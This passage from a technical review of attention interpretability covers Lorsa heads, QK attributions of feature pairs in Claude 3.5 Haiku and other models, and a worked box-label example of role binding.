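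They conclude that training finds something in the QK circuits that the original weights don't contain. That may be true, but the improvement is only about one percentage point. The original heads' attention patterns are enough to recover most of what this Lorsa layer reproduces, so its main contribution is probably a finer division of what those heads copy.

### Errors, dead heads and readability

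A Lorsa layer usually leaves more of the attention output unexplained than an SAE on the same layer. He and colleagues expected this, because the SAE takes as input the same output it has to reconstruct. Both methods tend to do poorly on the same layers and make large errors on the same tokens, and the directions of their errors are related. He and colleagues suggest that both methods miss very rare features, or that part of the output isn't a sparse sum of directions. Either way, adding an SAE to a Lorsa layer would probably not recover much of what the Lorsa layer misses.

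Most heads in a Lorsa layer also remained inactive, despite a search for better training settings. Wang and colleagues, from the same team, later applied their remedy for dead SAE features to Lorsa. They divided the Lorsa heads into as many groups as the layer has original heads. They initialized each group with the query and key weights of one original head, and with value and output directions inside the subspaces that head uses. The share of dead weights fell sharply and the reconstruction improved.

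OpenMOSS's current documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, strongly recommends starting from the original weights in this way and still advises keeping the original model's QK dimension. Its example settings for one layer of Qwen3-1.7B have 16 QK circuits and 65,536 OV heads, so 4,096 heads would share each attention pattern, compared with 64 or 128 in the 2025 experiments. A layer with these settings could distinguish very finely between the things it copies, but it would have only 16 attention patterns for selecting tokens.

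He and colleagues used automated interpretability to compare the readability of Lorsa heads and SAE features. GPT-4o described each head or feature from eight texts that activated it most strongly, then used the description to predict how the head or feature would behave on four more such texts and four random ones. The researchers did this once for activation strengths and once for the contributions of source tokens, using the z pattern for Lorsa and direct feature attribution for SAEs.

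The 24 comparisons used 100 heads or features from each of Pythia's 12 layers. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and SAEs in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. He and colleagues call the methods "comparable", which seems right, since about one in 20 such tests gives a significant result by chance. Both methods scored lower in later layers. He and colleagues say this may be because the heads there mix more meanings or because GPT-4o is bad at recognising connections over long distances.

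The test on source tokens comes closest to testing role binding, but a description such as "attends from a question to a box label" could score well on it without explaining why one label got more attention than another.

### An induction head for "you"

He and colleagues found more specific versions of many known kinds of heads. Pythia's Lorsa layers have separate induction heads for surnames, abbreviations, the token "ve" and Italian text. Other heads continue a number sequence, expand or form abbreviations, or suppress repetition of an earlier subject. In Llama, some heads attend to words on one topic, such as the presidency, from all the later tokens in a sentence. The ICLR version of their paper adds *subtoken induction heads*, which match characters rather than whole tokens. These could help when a name is tokenized differently at two places in a text.

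The example that He and colleagues explain in most detail is an induction head for "you" in Pythia-160M. They trained SAEs on the Lorsa layer's input and output and looked for the features most closely connected to each part of the head:

| Part of the head | Features |
|---|---|
| Query | The current token is X |
| Key | The previous token is X; the current token is "you" |
| Value | The current token is "you" or "your" |
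| Output | "You" comes next |

X stands for a number of words that often come before "you", such as "with", "thank" and "do".

For example, suppose a text contains "thank you" and "with them" and ends with a second "thank". The query matches the key at "you", because the token before it is "thank". The head attends to "you", reads a large value and becomes active. If the text instead contains "thank them" and "with you", the match is at "them", where this head reads almost nothing, so it should stay weak or inactive. The key feature for "you" itself may still draw some attention to the wrong token, but the match should outweigh it if the head works well.

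The two texts contain the same words in a different order, and part of the head depends on which word follows which. As in Ge and colleagues' "WebM" example, the link is only between neighbouring words.

The evidence for the match is indirect, though. He and colleagues measured query-side effects by removing one feature from the destination activation, recomputing the attention pattern and checking how much it changed. They did the same at the source tokens for the key side. They ranked features by the largest change they caused anywhere in a million tokens, which could favour features that matter a lot in a few unusual texts. This procedure can show that "the current token is 'thank'" and "the previous token is 'thank'" both matter, but the conclusion that they matter together is inferred from the same words appearing on both sides. A decomposition into feature pairs would test this directly.

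Such a decomposition would need a pair for each word that X stands for. He et al. suggest this may be why attention units, their term for the separate behaviours Lorsa is meant to isolate, need more than one QK dimension.

The head for "you" is also the paper's clearest example of a unit that the original model spreads over several heads. It draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, which both perform induction. This even split would be hard to guess from the original heads alone, because head 5.0 had more than six times the effect of head 5.7 on induction in general.

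To measure how common this is, He and colleagues estimated how much each original head contributes to each Lorsa head, averaged over more than a million tokens. They then counted how many original heads together account for over 90% of each Lorsa head. In Pythia-160M, one original head was enough for roughly half of the Lorsa heads, two for about a quarter, three for an eighth, and more than three for the remaining eighth.

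The paper's main text gives the share of units spread over several heads as about 25%, while its appendix gives about half. The 25% figure matches the share of Lorsa heads that need three or more original heads. Since "several" ordinarily includes two, half seems the better reading of the data. However, the 90% threshold is quite strict, so a unit that gets 85% of its strength from one head counts as spread, even though studying that head alone would reveal most of what the unit does.

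### Heads for "36+62="

In Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues studied Lorsa heads that are active on simple arithmetic. They identified them with path patching, which removes a head's output and measures the effect on the prediction without letting it pass through other attention heads. For "36+62=", they describe six heads that bring information about the two numbers to the last token:

| Number | Lorsa head | Active when the number … |
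|---|---|---|
| First | 16.20791 | is between 27 and 43 |
| First | 16.20931 | ends in 4, 5 or 6 |
| First | 16.20947 | ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| Second | 15.3646 | ends in 2 |
| Second | 15.3813 | is between 55 and 99 |
| Second | 15.4001 | is between 38 and 63 |

Together, the conditions leave one possibility for each number. The first must end in 6, the only digit that satisfies both conditions on the last digit, and 36 is the only such number between 27 and 43. The second must be between 55 and 63 and end in 2, which leaves 62. No single head represents 36 or 62. The information needed to identify both numbers is available to later layers, but this doesn't show that those layers combine the conditions in this way.

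The heads' activity depends on the order of the two numbers, not just on which numbers appear. He and colleagues recorded each head's activity on a 100 × 100 grid of additions, which includes every pair of numbers in both orders. Head 16.20791 is active on "36+62=" but not on "62+36=", because 62 is outside its range for the first number.

The order of the numbers matters in subtraction but not in addition, where the sum is the same either way. Head 15.3646 responds to the second number in addition and the smaller number in subtraction, so it should be active on both "95−62=" and "62−95=". A researcher could tell from the z pattern whether the 62 came first or second, but the later layers receive only the head's strength and would have to get the order from other heads. Head 15.3648, which responds to numbers ending in 4, behaves the same way.

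These heads show why it matters how the QK circuit selects a token. If it gave smaller numbers higher scores, the softmax would favour the smaller of the two without slot information or even a direct comparison. For the heads that follow the first or second number, the circuit could use the number's position or its place relative to the plus sign. He and colleagues don't explain which it is.

The arithmetic prompts all have the form "number, operator, number, equals sign", so a number's role always matches its position. Comparing "62−36=" with "Subtract 36 from 62" would separate role from position, because both subtract 36 but the numbers appear in a different order. The arithmetic heads show which number came from which place in a fixed template. A head that followed the subtracted number through both wordings would be stronger evidence of role binding.

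### Lorsa and transcoders in one graph

A Lorsa layer replaces attention and a transcoder can replace an MLP layer, so together they can replace all the layers of a model. He et al. first tried this on a two-layer transformer, using Ge et al.'s method to find the most important feature pairs. This produced a clear graph of induction, including the pairs behind the attention, but the model was too small to do anything more interesting.

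Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that influence the queries or keys of later heads failed in their larger models. Explaining the box text would require such a connection, from a head that stores information about the jam at the label Z to a later head whose QK circuit uses that information.

The team introduced *complete replacement models*, which combine Lorsa with transcoders, on February 12, 2026, according to the news list in *Llamascopium*, the page for OpenMOSS's software library. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that users of the website Neuronpedia could generate attribution graphs with these models for Qwen3-1.7B. The Lorsa layers in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* have about 16,000 heads each, with 64 active per token.

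In these graphs, each active Lorsa head is a separate node. Selecting a node shows the head's z pattern and a list of the query features, key features and feature pairs that contributed most to its attention. Lin and colleagues present this list as the reason the head attends from one position to another. The list adds information missing from graphs with frozen attention patterns, and readers can see what a head copied alongside the features behind its attention.

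Heads that share a QK circuit have the same scores, so they also have the same feature pairs for any two tokens. In the box text, the head for Z and the head for O would have identical lists at each label, and a user would have to compare the pairs at Z with those at O to find out what favoured Z.

Kamath and colleagues also list feature pairs in their graphs, but they decompose the scores of the original model's heads. Lorsa's pairs explain scores in the replacement layer, so researchers also have to show that the original model selects its tokens in the same way. Lin and colleagues give no figures on how closely the combined layers reproduce Qwen3-1.7B. All the published experiments on Lorsa seem to come from the team that developed it, though the public graphs should make it easier for others to test the method.

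*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model itself further until its attention becomes sparse. On ten attribution graphs, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the original model. These are pairs of tokens, so the graphs show more clearly where information came from but don't break the attention scores into features. The method avoids using a replacement layer, whose attention might differ from the model's own, but the additional training could change how the model selects a token.

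## 2025: Attributing attention scores to feature pairs in a large model

Most work on feature pairs up to mid-2025 used small models such as GPT-2 Small. In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues decomposed attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chat model from Anthropic. Like Ge and colleagues, they multiplied features from existing dictionaries through the QK weights, without using the trained mask from *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They call the resulting terms *QK attributions*.

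They wanted these terms to fill the gap that frozen attention patterns leave in attribution graphs. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt", such a graph has a strong edge from "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". The edge shows what the model copied, but not which heads copied it or why they attended to "Sally" rather than the other words.

### Every term in the score

Kamath and colleagues describe the activations at both tokens with the same residual-stream SAE. In the SAE notation used earlier, with decoder directions $d_i$ and a constant $b$, the nine blocks of terms in the score fall into four groups:

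$$s = \underbrace{\sum_{i,j} f_i(x_{dst})\, f_j(x_{src})\; d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j}_{\text{feature pairs}} + \underbrace{\sum_j f_j(x_{src})\; b^\top W_{QK}\, d_j}_{\text{general preferences}} + \underbrace{x_{dst}^\top W_{QK}\, b}_{\text{source constant}} + r$$

The general preferences don't depend on the destination token, so if one of these terms is large, the head tends to attend to a feature such as "name" from any destination. The term with the source constant covers three of the nine blocks and is the same for every source token, so without normalisation or rotary position encoding it cancels in the softmax. The remainder $r$ collects the last four blocks, which can't be labelled because they all contain an SAE error.

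Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and show each feature's label next to its partner's. Readers will usually look only at the top of the list.

### Normalisation and position

Many models rescale an activation before computing its query and key. Layer normalisation, a common version, subtracts the mean $\bar x$ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and applies a learned scale $g$ and offset $\beta$:

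$$\tilde x = g \odot \frac{x - \bar x}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

Kamath and colleagues replace this step with a linear approximation, apply it to every feature direction, and add $\beta$ to the constant. If we hold $\sigma(x)$ at its observed value, the terms still add up exactly for the observed text. They don't fully predict what happens when we remove a feature, because that changes $\sigma(x)$ too. Suppose an activation consists of two features at right angles, with strengths 3 and 4. When the model rescales the activation to length 1, the weaker feature's strength becomes 0.6. If we remove the stronger feature, the weaker one's strength after rescaling is 1 instead, and all its contributions to scores grow in proportion.

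Position causes a different complication. Many models newer than GPT-2 use *rotary position encoding*, which rotates each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. Write $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$. The score becomes

$$s = \big(R_{dst} W_Q\, x_{dst}\big)^\top \big(R_{src} W_K\, x_{src}\big) = x_{dst}^\top\, W_Q^\top R_{-\Delta} W_K\; x_{src}, \qquad \Delta = dst - src$$

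The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the tokens. A head's QK matrix therefore depends on this distance, and so does the strength of a feature pair. Suppose one feature's query and another's key point in the same direction, in a plane that turns by 30 degrees per token. The pair adds 1 to the score at distance 0, nothing at distance 3, and −1 at distance 6. Real heads combine many planes that turn at different speeds, so the strength of a pair may change slowly or hardly at all.

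*Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* presents a way to keep one fixed matrix per head. In the notation used here, it moves the rotations into the activations:

$$s = \big(M_{dst}\, x_{dst}\big)^\top W_{QK}\, \big(M_{src}\, x_{src}\big), \qquad M_{dst} = W_Q^{+} R_{dst} W_Q, \quad M_{src} = W_K^{+} R_{src} W_K$$

Here $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, which undoes a matrix as far as possible. The same trick turns a head's query bias into a vector $W_Q^{+} b_Q$ that we add to the activation, and likewise for the key bias. This requires query and key weights that we can invert without magnifying small errors, which, according to the note, is true of the heads of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. The score and the contribution of each feature pair stay the same, but we only need to compute singular vectors, such as those Franco and Crovella use, once per head.

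Neither version separates position from content in the final list. A researcher has to compare a pair's strength at several distances to find out whether it comes from what the two tokens contain or from how close together they are. Kamath and colleagues describe their method for attention without rotary encoding and say that it extends to other common designs.

### Finding the heads that matter

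A QK attribution explains one score, for one head and two tokens. A large model computes far too many scores to read, so Kamath and colleagues first look for the heads that carried the information of interest. Take an edge in the graph from feature $s$ at the source token to feature $t$ at the destination token, one layer later. The *head loading* of head $h$ on this edge is

$$\ell_h = A_h(dst, src)\; a_s\, a_t\; \big(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, d_s\big)$$

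where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the two features. The bracket is the amount of feature $t$ that the head writes for each unit of feature $s$ it reads. Suppose one head has an attention weight of 0.9 and a bracket of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.3 and a bracket of 2. If both features have a strength of 1, the loadings are 0.09 and 0.6. The second head matters more although it attends to the token less.

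A head loading takes the attention weight as given, and the QK attributions for the same head explain the score that produced that weight. Unlike the fixed loadings of a multi-token transcoder, a head loading is specific to one edge on one text.

The formula only works when the information passes through a single attention layer. Anthropic's earlier graphs used transcoder features, which can lie many layers apart, and the information may pass through several heads in sequence between them. With 32 heads per layer, there are 33 ways through each layer, counting skipping it, so five layers allow about 39 million paths.

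Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing a set of features after every layer, which breaks each path into single-layer steps. Several heads can still share an edge, but they all belong to the same layer. However, effects through the MLP layers, which were linear with transcoders, are now nonlinear. An edge that passes through an MLP may therefore be hard to interpret, or may apply only to the text being analyzed.

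### Names after "Aunt"

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" in two steps. At the first "Sally", a group of heads matches a query-side "first name" feature with a key-side feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". These heads attend to "Aunt" and write at "Sally" that the previous token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" both because it is a name and because it is the name of an aunt or uncle.

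To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues selected between 3% and 10% of the model's heads by their loadings. They changed the strength of the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where these heads computed their scores. Without the features, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead of repeating "Sally".

The features "first name" and "title" describe a token's content, while "name of an aunt or uncle" describes a role that "Sally" has only because of the word before it. But this feature would fit the name of every aunt in the text, so if Aunt Sally and Aunt Mary both appeared, the feature pair would raise both their scores. Kamath and colleagues suggest that position might then matter, with the model choosing the most recent name, but they left the question for later.

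When the aunt's name is Mary Sue and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". Two independent pairs draw attention to "Sue":

| Destination feature | Source: "token after 'Mary'" | Source: "name of aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | strong | weak |
| "Name of aunt or uncle" | weak | strong |

One pair matches neighbouring words and the other matches a role. Together they show that the interaction has a rank of at least two. In a rank-one table, each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column, so the product of the two diagonal entries equals the product of the other two. The weak off-diagonal entries then couldn't both be near zero.

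Even the two pairs are a simplification, because Kamath and colleagues found several other terms, including these heads' general preference for names. They report no intervention for this text.

Other induction heads match things other than words. Luger and colleagues found a head that, in a poem, attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The strongest feature pair matches an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit works as it does in ordinary induction, so explaining only the head's output would miss the rhyme.

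### An antonym in French

Haiku answers "grand" when given the French for *The opposite of "small" is*. An earlier attribution graph had shown edges from features for "small" to features for "large", and researchers suspected that special attention heads reverse the meaning. The head loadings confirmed that a limited group of heads carries these edges.

These heads' attention depends on "opposite" features on the query side and "adjective" features on the key side. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "opposite" features, the model became much less likely to output "grand" and began to predict "petit" or French synonyms such as "faible". Weakening the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

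The query feature describes what the model has to do, and the key feature describes the content of the source token. Neither identifies "petit" as the word whose opposite the model must give. This works because the text contains only one candidate adjective. With a second adjective, the model would need something else to choose between them.

### Multiple-choice answers

In another example, the model has to choose the year World War II ended: (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. It answers "B". The older graph shows a direct edge from the label "B" to the answer, but again leaves out how the model chose B.

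A fairly small group of heads is responsible for the edge. The decisive key-side feature is "correct answer", which pairs with a query-side feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. The "correct answer" feature also interacts with the query-side constant, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even when there is no such question.

Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" feature on the tokens of B, and in two further tests also strengthened it on the tokens of A or C. The model's choice changed with the feature, which is good evidence that the feature steers the heads. The evidence is less precise about which token matters, because they changed the feature from the content of one option up to the content of the next, a range that includes the next option's label.

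This key feature represents a role that depends on the question. If the question were about American independence, 1776 would be the correct answer instead of 1945. Unlike "box label", the feature is present at only one of the candidates, so it explains the choice between them. But the model learned in training when the war ended, whereas it can get the jam's location only from the text. The pair also doesn't explain how "B" became linked to "1945". Kamath and colleagues had proposed that an earlier step copies the label to the answer, where these heads then read it.

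They could trace the "correct answer" feature back one step, to features for 1945 as the year the war ended and for the question's mention of the end of the war. Beyond that, SAE errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

When Luger and colleagues later examined one of these heads on ordinary text, none of its strongest examples was a multiple-choice question. The head also attended to relevant material when the model had to classify a sentiment or when two people took turns speaking. In all these cases, the key side marks some content as relevant, and the query side indicates that the model is about to produce content with that mark. The features differ between cases, and the multiple-choice query feature was never active together with the sentiment key feature.

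To see whether the cases belong together, Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights. The result was close to those for other features that mark relevant content, although the features themselves were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream. They tentatively conclude that the head has one general, high-rank behaviour, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test. If they are right, "correct answer" is one of many marks that earlier layers can write for this head, and the interesting computation, which determines what gets marked, happens in those layers.

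### Testing whether "banana" and "yellow" agree

Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The model moves much the same features from "banana" in both cases, many of them generic features for nouns, but different heads move them. Kamath and colleagues call the heads that act on the true statement *concordance heads* and those that act on the false one *discordance heads*.

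In both groups, color features at the destination interact with banana features at the source:

| Feature pair | Effect on scores in concordance heads | Effect on scores in discordance heads |
|---|---|---|
| yellow × banana | raises | lowers |
| red × banana | lowers | raises |

When a concordance head attends to "banana", its output indicates that the property is plausible, while a discordance head's output indicates that the statement doesn't fit. This comparison happens in the QK circuit, so an analysis that freezes the attention pattern would miss it entirely.

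Kamath and colleagues then strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads for the true statement. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through concordance heads took a larger change than turning "Yes" into "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a statement may have to pass several checks to be accepted as true, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

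The same heads seem to check sums. For "18+5=23", a feature for numbers five apart is active at "23" and matches the "5". If the text has a 6 instead of the 5, the signs reverse. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out 18+5 and then compares the result with 23.

The feature pairs here compare the contents of two tokens, and they depend on facts about bananas or numbers that are stored in the model's weights. The pair "yellow × banana" describes a link of this kind, so it would not record that one particular banana in a story was blue.

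Luger and colleagues found another head that attends when things don't match. They wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of cases, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Countries and their own cities have somewhat similar activations in the residual stream (average cosine similarity 0.17), but in this head the countries' queries point away from the keys of their own cities (−0.47).

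On real text the same head was much harder to interpret. In a passage about Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An earlier head had copied a Zambian feature to "a" from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. A model would need a similar copying step to store the jam's location at the label Z.

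### What the lists of pairs leave out

The lists explain individual scores but not how those scores compete, so Kamath and colleagues have to find by hand the feature pairs that lowered other tokens' scores. In a November 2025 follow-up, Anthropic researchers found that such a negative pair could lower the correct answer's score enough for the heads to select a wrong one. Luger and colleagues still examined one pair of tokens at a time in 2026, and point out that this hides any rule of the form "attend to A if present, otherwise to B".

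Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, take the softmax into account in a simple way. They split scores by the earlier head or MLP layer that wrote to the source token, not by feature. They measure how much a component's contributions vary over the source tokens:

$$\text{interaction} = \operatorname{std}_{src}\big(x_{dst}^\top W_{QK}\, c_{src}\big)$$

where $c_{src}$ is what the component wrote at that token. A component that adds 5 to the scores of all three tokens in a text gets a value of 0, because the softmax ignores it. One that adds 0, 0 and 3 gets about 1.4. In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, these values and similar ones for MLP layers agreed well with the damage from removing the components (rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.96 within a layer).

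The same measure would work for feature pairs and would rank pairs with no effect on attention lower. It wouldn't show which token a pair favours, and a large contribution can still be irrelevant to the task. When Chen and colleagues traced predictions back through GPT-2 Small, components in the first layer received a lot of credit even on control texts that didn't involve the task.

Interventions are the best answer to this problem, but those on Haiku are fairly coarse. As in the experiment by Yan and colleagues, weakening one feature removes all of its pairs at once. In the Aunt Sally case, the researchers also had to change many heads together. They suspect that when one head stops attending, heads in later layers make up for it. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads.

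None of the Haiku texts resembles the two box texts, which contain the same items and differ only in how those items are paired. Kamath and colleagues list *entity binding*, another name for role binding, among the applications they most want to study next. Lee and colleagues studied it in 2026.

### Rules that hold across texts

A feature pair that explains a head's attention in one text may also suggest too broad a rule. One Haiku head attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", and the feature pairs suggested that it does so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried the years one by one, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

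The rules that Friedman and colleagues extract from GPT-2 Small are meant to hold across texts. They rest on a value score for each input feature and an attention score for each pair, with $u$ as the encoder direction of the output feature:

$$\text{value}(k) = u^\top W_V\, d_k, \qquad \text{attn}(q, k) = d_q^\top W_{QK}\, d_k$$

The signs and sizes of these scores lead to three types of rules:

| Type | How it works | Example in GPT-2 Small |
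|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram rule | $q$ attends to $k$, and $k$ activates the output feature | Active at "then" after "If" |
| Absence rule | $q$ attends more to a distractor $k'$, whose value score is negative | Active at "com" after "://", unless "twitter" is present |
| Counting rule | Matching tokens compete with others for attention | More active the more often "games" occurs |

The SAE for the inputs has 24,576 features, so each head has about 600 million possible pairs. To narrow the search, Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of them, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They rank these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how sensitive the output feature is to each pair on a small set of texts. The second ranking found more of the active cases with few pairs, but also produced more false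 positives.

Absence rules come from competition in the softmax. In the example, "twitter" has a value score of only −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so it lowers the output mainly by drawing attention away from other tokens. Suppose "://" has a scaled score of 2 and a value of 10, "twitter" has a score of 4 and a value of 0, and we ignore all other tokens. The output is then 10 without "twitter", 1.2 with one copy of it, and 0.3 with four.

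Friedman and colleagues tested this in the first layer by adding distractor words to the start of real texts. The average activation fell further with each added copy. Someone who labels the feature from its strongest examples would probably miss the rule, because those texts don't contain "twitter".

The frequency of absence rules is less clear. For the first layer, the abstract gives over a fourth of features and the introduction over a third. The results section reports distractors for a majority of features. That figure presumably covers all layers, since distractors become more common in later ones. These figures come from the weights and require only that a suitable distractor exists somewhere in the dictionary. In texts that matched a skip-gram rule, the distractor was present 5 to 25% of the time.

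Counting works through the same competition for attention. Suppose a head gives the first token a fixed weight of 4 and each occurrence of "games" a weight of 1. One occurrence gets a fifth of the attention, two together get a third, and three together get about 43%. The output therefore grows with the count, even though no single feature pair represents a number. Friedman and colleagues isolated only a few such cases.

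Their rules use one feature at each token. They point out that a match between "If" and "then" might fail when the words are far apart, because a negative pair of positional features could cancel it. The search also assumes that the features a head copies are the ones that attract its attention. They give the counterexample of an output feature for "the previous token is an adjective", which would get its attention from position and its value from meaning.

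The box text would also violate this assumption. The output feature for "say Z" should have a high value score for the label Z. But a key feature such as "the jam is in this box" could equally occur at O, so there is no reason to expect it to promote Z in particular, and its value score may be close to zero. The search would then discard the feature before checking whether it attracts attention.

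## What a feature pair can reveal about roles

A key feature such as "the jam is in this box" would explain why a head attended more to one label than another. The box text shows what such an explanation would include and omit. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

### The box text in numbers

The first text is "The hat is in box O. The jam is in box Z. Which box is the jam in?" One head at the last token has to select between the labels O and Z. For now, we ignore all other tokens and assume the scores are already divided by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$.

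Suppose both labels have the key feature "box label" with a strength of 1. The query feature "question about a box" also has a strength of 1, and the pair adds 2 to the score. Both labels then score 2, and the head splits its attention evenly. Exchanging the boxes doesn't change these scores, because O and Z are both still box labels. The head copies both labels with equal weight, so the model can do no better than chance at choosing between them.

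We can now add a key feature, "paired with jam", that is active only on the label of the jam's box. It contributes 3 when the query contains "question about the jam".

| Text | Key features | Score of O | Score of Z | Attention to O | Attention to Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jam in box Z | "box label" only | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Jam in box O | "box label" only | 2 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| Jam in box Z | both | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5% | 95% |
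| Jam in box O | both | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 | 95% | 5% |

The 95% comes from the softmax, $e^5/(e^5 + e^2) \approx 0.953$.

The "box label" pair supplies two fifths of the winning score but has no effect on how the head divides attention between the labels, which depends on the other pair. It does increase the attention that labels get relative to other words. If ten other tokens each have a score of 0, Z gets about 90% of the attention with this pair and 65% without it.

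*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the term "attention potential" for the part of a pair's contribution that doesn't depend on the text. In the example, the potential is 3 whichever box holds the jam, so a table of potentials would contain the general rule but not the jam's location.

### What each kind of method shows

If the head's OV circuit copies labels, the methods describe the same step in different ways:

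| Method | Jam in box Z | Jam in box O |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on the attention output | "say Z" is active | "say O" is active |
| Source attribution or z pattern | The label came from the token "Z" | The label came from the token "O" |
| Feature pair | "question about the jam" × "paired with jam" raises Z's score | The same pair raises O's score |

The output feature and its source token both change when the boxes change, but this would also happen if the head always read the last label. The feature pair can rule out this shortcut if its features have been interpreted correctly.

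Only the token where the key feature is active indicates where the jam is. Adding up each pair's contributions over many texts without keeping the token positions would lose the binding again.

### The link that an earlier head wrote

In this example, the "paired with jam" feature is already active on the right label when the head computes its score. An earlier step must therefore have done the hard part, matching the object to its label, and the later head's QK circuit only reads the result. The same is true of Kamath and colleagues' "Aunt Sally" text, where earlier heads had recorded at "Sally" that the previous word was "Aunt".

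We can see why the earlier step matters by making it fail. Suppose an earlier head is supposed to copy each object to the label of its box, but it attends equally to every object mentioned so far. The first label comes after the hat only, so it gets "paired with hat" at a strength of 1. The second label comes after both objects and gets both features at 0.5. If the hat has a matching pair of its own, also with a strength of 3, the later head's scores are:

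| Question | First label | Second label | Attention to the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the hat | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 82% |
| About the jam | 2 | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 82% |

The later head mostly attends to the right label for both questions, and its strongest feature pairs also look right, although the earlier head never matched each object to its box. The sentence "The hat and the jam are in boxes O and Z, respectively" would reveal this problem. Both objects come before both labels, so the earlier head writes the same features at O and Z, and the two labels get the same score.

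A full account therefore also has to decompose the earlier head's score to explain why that head attended from Z to "jam" rather than "hat", perhaps because of a pair that favours words in the same sentence. If an MLP layer helped to form the key feature, the account has to include that layer too. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues argue in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that dictionary methods describe which features are present but not how a network forms them. They study MLPs that lack the usual element-wise nonlinearity and compute every output as a sum over pairs of inputs. In these MLPs, a table of feature pairs can show how an output feature arises, much as it does for an attention score. Most competitive language models, however, use MLPs with an element-wise nonlinearity.

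Word order limits where a model can link an object to its label. Attention only reads from earlier tokens, so information about the jam can reach the label Z in "The jam is in box Z" but not in "Box Z contains the jam". Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that in the second case the model must first retrieve a pointer to the answer, then use it to find the right token. The last head's strongest feature pair might match this pointer with the label Z, and neither feature would be related to jam.

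*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) describes a circuit that seems to start after the link exists. Oh and Demberg studied a harder box task, in which the text also swaps the contents of two boxes. In Gemma 2 9B, they reduced the circuit to 38 of the model's 672 attention heads. It chose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

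Oh and Demberg's initial circuit included a group of heads that seemed to anchor the binding, but the reduction removed all of them. They suggest that the binding may already have been in the residual stream, which their procedure preserves. If so, a circuit can perform nearly as well as the model and still omit the step that linked objects to boxes.

### Relations hidden inside a feature

Wattenberg and Viégas raise a more general worry that networks may combine features in ways that a list of features doesn't record. They suggest that finding a relation may require looking at pairs of tokens instead of single ones. Feature pairs partly address the worry because they connect two tokens. But each half of a pair is still a feature from a list, and the relation could be hidden inside that feature.

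For instance, an SAE might learn one feature for "jam in box Z" and another for "jam in box O". The head would then appear to use a different pair in each text, and we would miss the rule that applies to both. With 100 objects and 26 labels, the dictionary would need 2,600 of these combined features, but only 126 if it had separate features for the paired object and the label.

Wattenberg and Viégas show how a network could produce this many combinations. Suppose it binds two vectors, $x = \sum_i a_i v_i$ and $y = \sum_j b_j v_j$, by multiplying them and projecting the result back to the original number of dimensions:

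$$r = \pi(x y^\top) = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; \pi(v_i v_j^\top)$$

A set of $m$ features then gives $m^2$ possible directions. Many combinations may be too rare for a dictionary to learn. Their contribution to an attention score would probably end up in the SAE's error term.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer one reply, which is that such a feature may have parts we can recover. They model an activation with a *tensor product representation*, which multiplies each item, or filler, by its role and adds up the products:

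$$h \approx W\, \mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i\, r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

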